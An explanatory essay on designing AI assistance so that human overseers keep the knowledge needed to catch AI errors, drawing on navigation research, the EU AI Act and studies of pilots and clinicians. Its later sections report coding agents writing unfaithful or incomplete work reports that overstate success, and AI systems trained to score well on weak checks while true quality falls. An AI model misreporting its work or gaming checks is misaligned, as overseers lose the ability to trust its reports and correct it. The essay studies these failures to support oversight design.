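# Designing AI assistance that keeps human overseers able to catch AI errors

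## What an overseer must know to notice an AI error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system and intervening, and succeeds to the extent that harm becomes less likely or less severe. This person is the *overseer*. A driver who can ignore the satnav is an overseer in a small way. Another example, from the paper, is a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans.

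An overseer who cannot tell a wrong output from a right one is a weak safeguard. Oversight therefore depends heavily on what overseers know, and on whether the AI's help adds to that knowledge, leaves it unchanged or slowly replaces it. The form of the help may matter. A navigation app can get a driver to the right street by speaking each turn or by showing a map, but the two methods may leave drivers knowing rather different things about the town.

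Dana Yao, a traveller in Japan, went up Mount Misen relying on ChatGPT's answer that the last ropeway down left at 17:30. But the ropeway had already closed, and Yao was stuck at the top, according to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, which draws on a BBC interview. Since 17:30 is an ordinary time for a last ropeway, the answer looked just as it would have if it were correct, and rereading it more carefully would not have helped. To find the mistake, Yao needed another source, such as the operator's timetable or a notice at the station.

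To notice an AI error, an overseer needs an *independent world model*, which is what the overseer knows about the task and its setting that did not come from the AI output under review. For example, a driver might know that the river lies west of the town. A clerk who reviews an AI's decisions on insurance claims might remember from reading the policy that it excludes flood damage.

*AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) describes a case in which the overseer was not the person who had the knowledge to catch the error. An AI-generated article on the Tasmania Tours website recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs", which do not exist. Scott Hennessey, who owns the company behind the site, normally reviews each post but was out of the country when this one appeared. Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel in Weldborough, was soon getting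 about five phone calls a day about the springs. She had no need to investigate, because she knew that the local river is freezing and that the prospectors who stand in it wear wetsuits. Hennessey, whose company is based in another state, might not have caught the error even from the office, since the phrase "a peaceful escape" gives no sign that the springs don't exist.

An overseer can notice some errors without outside knowledge. If an output contradicts itself or gets a sum wrong, a careful reader needs little more than logic to see it. This works better on long outputs than on short ones, because an answer as short as "17:30" can't contradict itself.

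Independence also comes in degrees. Suppose the clerk believes that a policy covers floods because the same AI summarised it that way last week. Under the definition above, this belief is independent of today's recommendation, but the same misreading of the policy could have caused both.

### Directives, direction cues and overviews

A *directive* is output that states what to do or conclude next. "Turn left" is a directive, and so is "approve the claim".

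An *overview* shows the situation, the options and how they relate, and leaves the choice to the person. In navigation, this is a street map with the destination marked. For the insurance claim, it could be a page that shows the policy's terms beside the dates, receipts and photographs, marks where they conflict, and lists the possible decisions with the consequences of each.

A *direction cue* lies between the two. It shows where the goal is but not which route to take, like an arrow on a phone that points straight at the station even when buildings are in the way. The nearest equivalent in AI work is a pointer to the place that matters, such as a highlight on one clause of the policy, without a verdict.

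Real products mix these. A satnav announces turns while showing a moving map. The CT tool in the example from Gaube and colleagues highlights suspect regions, which is a direction cue, but it also gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist will find it hard to read a very high score next to a region as anything but a conclusion.

Overviews can be wrong too. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes a man whom rangers met wandering around a trailhead at Mount Shasta, in California, with an AI-generated map that had prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), lead climbing ranger Nick Meyers called what was apparently the same map "terrible, like really bad." Meyers could see this at once because he knows the mountain, but it seems the man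 carrying the map could not.

A map contains many claims, while a time such as "17:30" contains only one. Each claim can conflict with something the reader sees or remembers, as when the map shows a ridge on the left that ought to be on the right. This is a good reason to expect overviews to help people catch errors, although having more claims also means there are more places for errors to occur.

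Someone who learns the layout of an area from an AI's map gets no help from that knowledge in checking the map itself. If the map was right, though, the knowledge may help a good deal in checking a later direction from the AI, such as "turn left".

### Landmarks, routes and cognitive maps

Researchers who study navigation distinguish several kinds of knowledge about a place. *Landmark knowledge* is the ability to recognise particular spots, such as a church or a petrol station. *Route knowledge* is knowing a sequence of turns and where to make them, such as left at the church, then second right after the petrol station. *Survey knowledge* is knowing how places lie relative to one another, which lets people work out new routes. Psychologists call the mental representation that holds survey knowledge a *cognitive map*.

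The differences matter when guidance is wrong. Suppose a visitor has walked from the station to the hotel a few times, and their phone now tells them to turn the wrong way at the church. If they know only landmarks, they may notice after a while that nothing looks familiar. If they know the route, they notice the conflict immediately, because they remember turning left at the church. But if the phone proposes a route they have never walked, they have no remembered turn to compare it with. It then helps to know that the hotel is north of the river and that this street runs south.

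Overseers mostly review new claims or scans, so remembering the steps for old cases is of limited help. They also need something like survey knowledge, which in wayfinding means an understanding of an area's overall layout. Experiments generally find that people who follow spoken turn-by-turn directions tend to gain less of this knowledge than people who use a map.

The difference between route and survey knowledge seems to have a real counterpart in AI-assisted work, but the comparison is an analogy. A clerk with something like route knowledge can go through the steps for a water-damage claim in the right order, while one with something like survey knowledge also understands why the policy excludes slow leaks, and so will hesitate when an AI recommends paying for a "burst pipe" behind a wall that has been mouldy for years. Experimenters can test a cognitive map by asking someone to point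 towards a landmark that is out of sight, but it is much less clear what the equivalent test would be for an insurance policy or a large body of software. A finding about navigators is therefore a reason to look for the same effect among overseers of AI, but only weak evidence that the effect is there.

### Knowing better and accepting the answer anyway

Peterson recounts that another visitor to Mount Shasta pitched a tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that this was allowed because AI had said so. The sign was evidence against the chatbot's answer, but the camper had an obvious motive for preferring that answer.

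This is *over-reliance*, which means accepting incorrect AI output when the person could have discovered the error. Yao over-relied on ChatGPT only if the real timetable was available to check, which is unclear from the story. Tourists who trusted the article about Weldborough are a similar case, since they could have checked it with one call to the hotel.

Such episodes reflect *automation bias*, which Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. The idea is older than today's AI and owes much to aviation. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on design lessons from the cockpit, reports that analyses of accidents after the introduction of autopilots found pilots who blindly accepted the system's output and others who failed to act because the system had not alerted them. If the AI doesn't flag a problem, the overseer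 has no output to disagree with and will notice the omission only by following the situation independently.

Overseers need knowledge to catch most AI errors, but having it does not guarantee that they will catch any. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses four requirements for an effective overseer: epistemic access (roughly, the overseer can find out what is going on), causal power (the overseer can change the outcome), self-control and fitting intentions. A sign gave the camper epistemic access, but it made no difference.

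### Counting the errors that remain

Two numbers describe how well an overseer does. The *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer notices and corrects. A *false override* is a case in which the overseer rejects an output that was right, and *f* is the share of right outputs that meet this fate. If the AI errs at rate *e*, then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

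The left-hand term counts the AI errors that the overseer misses, and the right-hand term counts the errors that the overseer introduces. The formula assumes that the overseer corrects every error they catch and that every false override produces an error.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two overseers review the same 1,000 outputs. The sceptical one catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs (*d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.02). The trusting one catches 20% of errors and wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct outputs (*d* = 0.2, *f* = 0.005).

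| AI error rate | Overseer | AI errors missed | False overrides | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | sceptical | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | trusting | 40 | 4.75 | about 45 |
| 2% | none | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2% | sceptical | 8 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
| 2% | trusting | 16 | 4.9 | 20.9 |

The sceptical overseer does better than the other when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but worse when it is wrong 2% of the time. The two do equally well at an error rate of about 3.6%. At 2%, both do slightly worse than no overseer at all. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the overseer catches wrong outputs more often than they spoil right ones. When the AI is nearly always right, there are few wrong outputs to catch and many right ones that the overseer could spoil.

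Missed errors and false overrides do different amounts of harm, however. If a false override counts as 1 and a missed error as *c*, then at the 2% error rate the sceptical overseer's total is 8*c* + 19.6 and the trusting overseer's is 16*c* + 4.9. The sceptical overseer has the lower total once *c* is above about 1.8, and in many settings *c* will be far higher. If overlooking a haemorrhage is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary second look, the totals are 99.6 for the sceptical overseer, 164.9 for the trusting one and 200 with no overseer.

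To raise *d* without also raising *f*, overseers must get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and that takes knowledge. An overseer who becomes more suspicious without learning anything will reject more of both, which raises *d* and *f* together. A study of a way of presenting AI output should therefore report both rates, because a high catch rate alone could come from people who reject half of what they see.

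The formula is cruder than real oversight in a few ways:

- An overseer may see that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one, and a false override may cost only a second look. Breaking the assumptions pushes the result up in the one case and down in the other.
- It treats *d* as fixed while *e* changes. This is doubtful, because people are bad at watching for rare events. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep their attention on such a task for more than about half an hour. A more accurate AI may therefore come with a less attentive overseer.
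- The size of *e* depends on what counts as one output. Anne Hardy, a tourism professor whom Ralphs quotes, puts the share of AI-generated itineraries with mistakes in them at 90%. If an itinerary has 20 items and mistakes strike them independently, this works out at only about 11% per item. Anyone who compares single directives with a long overview has to watch for this.

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In the table, the sceptical overseer reduces the errors of a 5% AI from 50 to 39, but this is complementarity only if the overseer would have made more than 39 errors without the AI. Gaube and colleagues call complementarity "synergy" and treat it as the most demanding of three goals for oversight, above taking over when the AI fails and detecting its errors. A hospital might be content with error detection if it aims to prevent the worst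 outcomes rather than achieve the best average.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for the systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, in the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

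- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, for example recognising people from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

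Most of the list concerns knowledge of the *system*. This is useful, since a camper who knows that chatbots get local rules wrong has a reason to look for a sign. But such knowledge only helps the camper decide when to doubt the chatbot, and the camper still needs the sign to learn the rule. Article 14 mostly implies the need for knowledge of the matter itself, because it is hard to see how anyone could spot an anomaly in a claim or a scan without it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell whether intervention is warranted.

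Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, sets the date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act) and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (covered by Annex I). The delay is partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Systems on the market before the 2027 and 2028 dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

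### Three positions on how AI should help

The law does not specify what the AI should show the overseer, and there are three main positions on this. The first is that AI should give overviews and leave the decision to the overseer, who then has to keep thinking about the situation and so keeps the knowledge needed to catch errors. The second is that AI should give directives, because they are quick and often right, and that other means, such as automatic tests or a second system, should catch the errors the overseer no longer can. The third is that timing matters more than form, and that overseers should reach their own judgement before they see the AI's answer so that they can compare the two.

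## The case for overviews that leave the decision to the person

When a clerk opens an insurance claim and finds "approve" at the top of the page, the natural next step is to look through the documents for anything wrong with approval, and to approve if nothing turns up. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, call this *backward reasoning*, working from a proposed answer back to the facts. Without the recommendation, the clerk would use the documents to work out what happened and what the policy covers before deciding. They call this *forward reasoning*, working from the facts towards an answer, and they want AI tools to support it.

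The clerk may read the same pages either way but will learn different things from them. A clerk who is checking "approve" looks for reasons not to approve, and may never think of other options, such as paying for the burst pipe but not for the mould. If the clerk instead works forward from the evidence, they form an account of the claim mostly independently of the AI and can compare the AI's answer with it. On this view, even a correct recommendation does harm, because it takes away the work through which overseers get to know the case.

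Zhang and Reicherts draw on their own earlier experiments, in which people received finished recommendations from an AI. Over-reliance rose with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period, so tiredness doesn't fully explain it. It was also much worse in difficult decisions than in easy ones. Zhang and Reicherts think this is because a recommendation does little to help people understand the problem, so those who are very unsure have little choice but to follow it. If so, this is a problem for oversight, because difficult cases are presumably where an AI errs most and a second opinion is most useful.

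The pilots interviewed did not want to trust an AI blindly or to have to check every recommendation. A wrong recommendation is especially burdensome in an emergency, because the pilot has to notice the error and then start the decision over with less time. A wrong entry in a table may do less harm, since the rest of the table is still useful.

### What the screens show and what they leave out

Zhang and Reicherts call their alternative *process-oriented support*. The designer finds out which part of a task people struggle with, and the AI then helps with that part instead of producing the result.

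Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a tool of this kind for airline pilots who have to divert to another airport. Pilots find this difficult mainly because the relevant information is in many places, so the screen has a map and a table of the surrounding airports that lists the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Yellow and red highlights mark possible problems and change with the emergency. For example, a 16-knot crosswind may not matter much on a normal day but could be critical with one engine out. Pilots can use the table throughout the flight, so they can have a plan ready before anything goes wrong.

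The tool lists airports by flying time unless the pilot sorts them differently, and it does not recommend one. Thirty of the 32 pilots in the study said the quick overview helped most, and several said that pilots at some airlines fill in much the same table by hand.

When people struggle with their own reasoning rather than with gathering facts, a tool can comment on that reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people managed a simulated investment portfolio. With a tool named ExtendAI, they first typed which funds they meant to buy or sell and why. The tool then returned their text with comments added in bold, for example about risks the plan overlooked. The researchers instructed the underlying language model not to recommend particular funds, but it occasionally did so in early testing.

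Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes a similar case by describing two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most AI decision aids still behave like Bluster. Miller calls tools that behave like Prudence *evaluative AI*.

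Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion. It lists seven possible diagnoses, with three in bold because the other four are unlikely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against. The screen does not show which of the three the tool rates highest. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar working tool for images of skin cancer.

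Miller wants evidence on both sides because good decision makers seem to look for it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives reasons for its own recommendation doesn't help with that search.

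Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, extends this idea to reasoning tools in general, arguing that they should be "pre-conclusive". A tool may test hypotheses, set out trade-offs or argue with its user, but the user draws the conclusion. Koon objects to explanations attached to a recommendation because they mostly describe how the AI reached its answer and need not help people reach their own. Koon also worries that if an AI beats people on some narrow measure, this will justify relying on it more, and in time there may be nobody left who can tell what the measure leaves out.

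It is not always clear when an overview becomes a conclusion. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose that the tool rank the hypotheses. In their medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie with a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. They regard the ranking as the system's assessment of the evidence rather than a decision, and a doctor could contest it by changing the weight of a symptom or adding evidence. But Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does. A ranking with a clear winner seems to carry the same risk.

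Advocates of this approach admit that it takes effort. Participants spent about 17 minutes on an investment decision with ExtendAI, including about eight minutes writing down their plan, and under nine minutes with a tool that simply recommended funds. They were evenly split on which they preferred. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes and time to think, which rules out much routine review. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well. In an early experiment reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people decided more accurately and relied on the AI less with this approach than with recommendations, though they also neglected slightly more good advice.

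### A database migration written three ways

An invented example shows what difference the form of the output can make. An online shop keeps its customers' phone numbers in one column of a database table. An AI agent proposes a *migration* (a change to the database's structure) that would copy the numbers into a new table of contact details and then delete the old column.

Before proposing this, the agent searched for programs that use the old column and found two, the website's checkout and the support desk's app. It missed the courier export, which sends the next day's addresses and phone numbers to the courier firm every night, because the export's code is in a repository (a separate store of code) that the agent did not search. If the column is removed, the export will fail. An engineer has to approve or reject the migration.

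As a directive, the output might be:

> Approve the migration. All tests pass.

The tests do pass, because they cover only the website and the support app. There is nothing in the output about phone numbers or a deletion, so it doesn't conflict with anything the engineer might know about couriers. To catch the error, the engineer would have to open the migration script unprompted, notice the deletion and remember the export.

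As a direction cue, it might be:

> Before you decide, look at line 14, which deletes the column "phone".

The engineer no longer has to find the deletion, but still has to remember the export, or ask who uses the phone numbers and search for the answer. This depends on the agent pointing at the right line. If its search had found no problem with the deletion, the agent might have pointed at the slow copying step instead, drawing attention away from the error.

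As an overview, it might be a page like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changes | Copies phone numbers to a new table, then deletes the old column |
| Customers affected | 412,000, of whom 388,000 have a phone number on file |
| Programs that use the old column | Website checkout, support desk app |
| Can it be undone? | Copying: yes. Deletion: only from last night's backup |
| Option A: copy and delete tonight | Any program that still uses the old column will fail |
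| Option B: copy tonight, delete in 30 days if nothing still uses the old column | The shop has to keep two copies in step for a month |
| Option C: keep both columns | Nothing fails, but the duplication is permanent |

The mistake is now on the screen, and an engineer who knows about the courier export can see that it is missing from the third row. An engineer who has never heard of the export but knows that the shop delivers parcels may wonder how the couriers get the phone numbers. Option B also limits the damage if nobody notices the mistake, because the export would keep working for a month and a proper check before the deletion could reveal the problem. The directive offers only one course of action, so an engineer who reads nothing else might not think of waiting.

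A drawback is that an engineer who doesn't know about the export now has a wrong answer to the question "who uses this column?" With only the direction cue, that question would still be open, and a conscientious engineer might search all of the shop's code.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that engineers who know of the export catch the error 60% of the time with the cue and 90% with the overview. Those who don't know of it catch the error 30% of the time with the cue, by searching, but only 10% with the overview, because the list looks complete. If half of all engineers know of the export, the catch rate is 45% with the cue and 50% with the overview. If only a fifth know of it, the rates are 36% and 26%. The cue and the overview do equally well when 40% know. As long as a complete-looking list discourages people from searching, an overview will be most helpful to people who already know something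 about the matter, and may do worse than a cue for everyone else.

### When the AI draws the overview

The main objection to this position is that if the AI writes the overview, the overseer's understanding of the situation is not independent of the AI. The overseer reasons from the AI's facts, including whatever the AI has omitted or slanted. The resulting mistake may even be harder to give up than a bad recommendation, because people tend to regard conclusions they have reasoned their way to as their own. Zhang and Reicherts report, as an advantage, that ExtendAI's users seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions.

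How much this matters depends on how often AI summaries mislead. Hospitals already use language models to summarise patients' records. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries of 25 hospital stays. Their own tool then picked out facts that seemed to be missing, and two doctors reviewed the top ten for each stay. The summaries had an average of 5.6 omissions that at least one doctor confirmed as clinically meaningful. The figure would be lower if both had to agree. It also does not show that the AI is worse than a doctor, since doctors leave things out too.

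AI summaries may well omit facts more often than they invent them. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five unsupported statements. The gap was small in another review, of emergency department summaries by the older GPT-4, where 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

Omissions are also harder to see, because missing information leaves no passage in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). Every sentence can be correct while a decisive condition is missing, as with the list of two programs in the migration overview.

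Summaries can also shift a source's tone. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive, in about 15% of their summaries of interviews and product reviews. One small model did so in 34.5%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, with high rates on science and public health.

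Reports by coding agents come closest to the migration example because the AI is describing its own work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied claims that agents had backed down from when a user challenged them, and most of these overstated how well the task had gone.

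In one such case, a user was getting database errors about missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything looked for them. The user discovered that the fix had failed by restarting the server and getting the same errors. The new code had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, so comparing the report with the edit might not have revealed the problem.

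*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used the same public collection of sessions to measure what such reports leave out. An agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. A summary is meant to omit most actions. It is more worrying that reports were no fuller in the sessions that later needed human correction. Reports also moved closer to the agent's stated plan as the work departed from it, so a report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed the plan.

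Other findings are more favourable. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) and found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 1.7%, though the rate ranged from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits.

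Much of the gap between 1.7% and 37% probably exists because the researchers counted different things. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that compares, for example, the length of the description with the size of the change. In a validation sample, it found only 55% of the real mismatches. Yang and colleagues counted a report if even one claim in it went beyond the records. The list of two programs would easily pass the automatic score but would probably fail this stricter standard, because the agent had not searched all the code.

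Agents also sometimes misreport the state of the environment they work in, which is what an overview mostly describes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, attributes 3.2% of reported failures to this kind of misreporting and 10.3% to agents misreporting their own actions.

### Links, fixed fields and logs

Defenders of overviews can reply that the overseer need not take the AI's word for everything on the page. The simplest remedy is to link each claim to its source, so that an overseer who follows the link can see when the source does not support the claim. Links do little to reveal omissions. In the migration overview, links beside "website checkout" and "support desk app" would lead to code that does use the old column. An engineer who followed both would be more confident in the list, even though it is still missing one item.

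Finding an omission means starting from the source and checking what the summary lacks. Lin and colleagues built a tool that does this. They trained a model on summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use, to pick out the sentences in a new record that a doctor would probably have covered. A language model then checks which of these are missing from the AI's summary. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary on average. But the tool learns from what doctors usually mention, so it may miss a fact that matters only in an unusual case.

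A fixed list of fields makes some omissions visible. If every migration overview must have a row for programs that use the old column, an agent that skips the question leaves an obvious blank. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a stricter scheme where a requirement stays marked as open until something in the record of the agent's work supports it. But a field can still hold a wrong answer, and people may forget about anything that has no field.

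The study by Zhang, Feger and colleagues tests for this kind of forgetting. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closes about an hour before landing. Hanover looks like a good alternative, but other flights bound for Hamburg will be diverting there too, and the table has no column for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They then counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

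| What the pilot had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table without any AI | 1 of 8 |
| Table with highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Table with highlights, then recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |
| Table with recommendations in the emergency only | 6 of 8 |

Only the last row differs significantly from the plain table, and with eight pilots in each group, the differences in the middle rows could easily be due to chance. Still, the result is fairly encouraging for fixed fields. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table avoided the mistake, at least five of them because they thought of the traffic, which was not on the screen.

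The study's results are less favorable for highlights, which are direction cues placed on top of an overview. The tool marked the slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and many pilots who considered them harmless found the red hard to ignore. Zhang and Reicherts cite this study as showing that process-oriented support led to less over-reliance. The raw numbers support this when the comparison is with recommendations, but pilots with highlights did no better than pilots with no AI.

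The most promising remedy is to draw part of the overview from records that the AI does not write. For example, the software around an agent automatically logs the agent's actions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note. A database also keeps its own record of the queries it receives. Yang and colleagues cite earlier advice to tie agents' status reports to such records.

Suppose the row on programs came from these logs instead of the agent's summary. The agent's log might show that it had searched only two of the shop's five repositories, so the engineer would know the list could be incomplete. The database's log for the past 30 days would show the courier export reading the customer table every night. Even an engineer who had never heard of the export could then catch the error.

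Logs have gaps of their own. A program can read all of a table's columns without naming them, so a search of the log for "phone" would miss that query. A report that runs once a year would probably not appear in 30 days of records. Logs are also long, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which people found agents' action records cumbersome to check. If the agent chooses which lines to show, the overview again depends on its judgement, whereas using fixed software to choose them requires the designer to know in advance what will matter.

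Another AI can check the report against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to do this claim by claim. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored with a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. But such a detector can find only conflicts between the report and the log. If the agent had written that it searched two repositories and found two programs there, the report would have been accurate, and the courier export would still have failed.

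## The case for directives, with errors caught by other means

An engineer who spends ten minutes on each migration overview can read about 45 in a working day, and a team of coding agents can easily propose more changes than that. Supporters of directives think this careful reading is a poor use of the engineer's time and would put the effort into automatic checks instead. They would have the shop run the migration overnight on a copy of its systems and see what breaks, so that nobody has to remember the courier export.

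### Speed, attention and access

*On giving and receiving directions* points out that people who navigate by map have to work out the turns themselves, which takes time and effort. Spoken directions make this work unnecessary.

The TravTek project in Orlando, Florida, tested one of the first satnavs in the early 1990s. *TravTek Evaluation Yoked Driver Study* (Inman, Sanchez and colleagues, 1995) sent sets of three cars between the same two places in rush-hour traffic. In each set, two drivers had the satnav, and the third used a paper map or phoned a help desk for directions. The satnav cut planning time by 80% and shortened the drive on some routes. About 98% of the drivers who had it completed the trip, compared with 88% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

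Dingus, McGehee and colleagues (1995), in *TravTek Evaluation Task C3*, compared forms of guidance more directly. Turn-by-turn information, whether heard, shown on a screen or printed on paper, worked better than a view of the whole route. Drivers navigated worst by far with the paper map, and the electronic route map without a voice was the least safe of the six arrangements. A printed list of directions in large type was one of the two best. This suggests that the form of the guidance mattered, not just the electronics.

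Other studies found smaller gains. Eby and Kostyniuk (1999), in *An On-the-Road Comparison of In-Vehicle Navigation Assistance Systems*, had 360 people drive trips of about 16 minutes. Two satnavs were each about 50 seconds faster than printed directions with a map. Knowing the area saved nearly as much time, about 45 seconds. One of the satnavs began each trip with only a direction cue (an arrow towards the destination and the distance). Its users made up 86% of the drivers who got lost, but only about seven people got lost.

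Lee and Cheng (2008) also found, in *Effects of using a portable navigation system and paper map*, that drivers did better with a satnav. Their trips were about 7% shorter in towns and 2% shorter in the country, according to iTnews' *Satnav means safer, greener driving, says study*.

The advantage doesn't always hold for people on foot. The Psychologist reports a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa in which people with a GPS device did worse than people with a paper map. The researchers suggested this was because the device was unfamiliar, its screen was often too small to show both the walker and the destination, and people looked down at it instead of around them.

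Directives also free people's attention and save them years of learning. Waters and Winter (2011), in *A wayfinding aid to increase navigator independence*, note that London taxi drivers take about four years on average to learn the city, whereas a satnav can produce a route through almost any city in seconds. Inuit hunters are known for finding their way across barren land without instruments, but many now carry GPS because it reduces the danger of getting lost in fog. Waters and Winter still worry that people depend on such devices because they have become so easy to use.

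The speed advantage probably carries over to AI-assisted work, since following a recommendation takes less time than working through a page of evidence. The results are less certain to carry over, because the driving studies mostly tested correct guidance. A clerk who approves the wrong claim also may never find out, while a driver whose satnav leads to the wrong street usually does on arrival.

Emergencies are a hard case for both sides. *Designing mobile spatial navigation systems from the user's perspective* (Ruginski, Giudice and colleagues, 2022) repeats the advice to show only sparse information to people under time pressure. But the pilots in the diversion study were especially worried about wrong recommendations in emergencies. In an emergency, a directive is the better choice only if it is very reliable, or if something faster than the pilot can check it.

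Some people cannot use a typical overview. A blind traveller can follow a spoken "turn left" but cannot see a map on a screen. Deaf drivers can read a map, but not easily while watching the road. Ruginski and colleagues also recommend keeping mental effort low, partly to help older people and people with dementia.

However, blind travellers need more than directives, which are all that most navigation systems give them. To make detours, they also need to know about places off the route. In one study that the review describes, blind people who heard descriptions of a complex building found their way around it about as well as sighted people who could see it. The solution is often to present an overview of the surroundings through sound or touch.

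This doesn't help someone who lacks the expertise. A shop owner who has never worked with databases will struggle with the migration overview in any medium. The owner can approve the change but can't really oversee it, so automatic checks may be the only protection.

### When checking is easier than producing

A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei calls this an asymmetry of verification and finds it in many tasks. If the AI's work is also much easier to check than to do, the overseer does not need to know how to do it, as long as the AI breaks its reasoning into steps the overseer can check.

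For example, an AI might recommend paying $2,140 on an insurance claim because the policy was in force on the day of the loss, clause 4 covers burst pipes, and the receipts add up to that amount. A new clerk could confirm all three reasons in a few minutes without knowing much about insurance.

The argument is strongest in mathematics and programming. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of code, which people can run, and proofs, which a program such as the proof assistant Lean can check step by step. The reader of such a proof needs to understand what the theorem states but not how the proof works.

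*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good check. It must accept only what is true, take far less work than producing the answer, and keep working when someone trains an AI to get past it. According to the paper, only formal domains such as computer-checked proofs, running programs and the rules of games have checks that meet all three. Human raters and AI judges fail the third condition if an AI is trained hard enough to get past them.

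Weak checks also lose much of their value when people use them to choose among many answers. Suppose each answer has a true quality and a score from the check, and the correlation between the two is *ρ*. In a simple model in the same paper, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring answer is

gain = *ρ* × gain with a perfect check

With *ρ* = 0.5, the check delivers half of the possible gain, regardless of how many answers it chooses from. A simulation with 4,096 answers gave 50.2%. The gain can be smaller in practice, because an AI trained against a fixed check may learn to score higher while the true quality of its answers falls.

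| Task | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Run the proof assistant | The theorem may not be the one that the person wanted |
| Code with good tests | Run the tests | Anything that no test covers |
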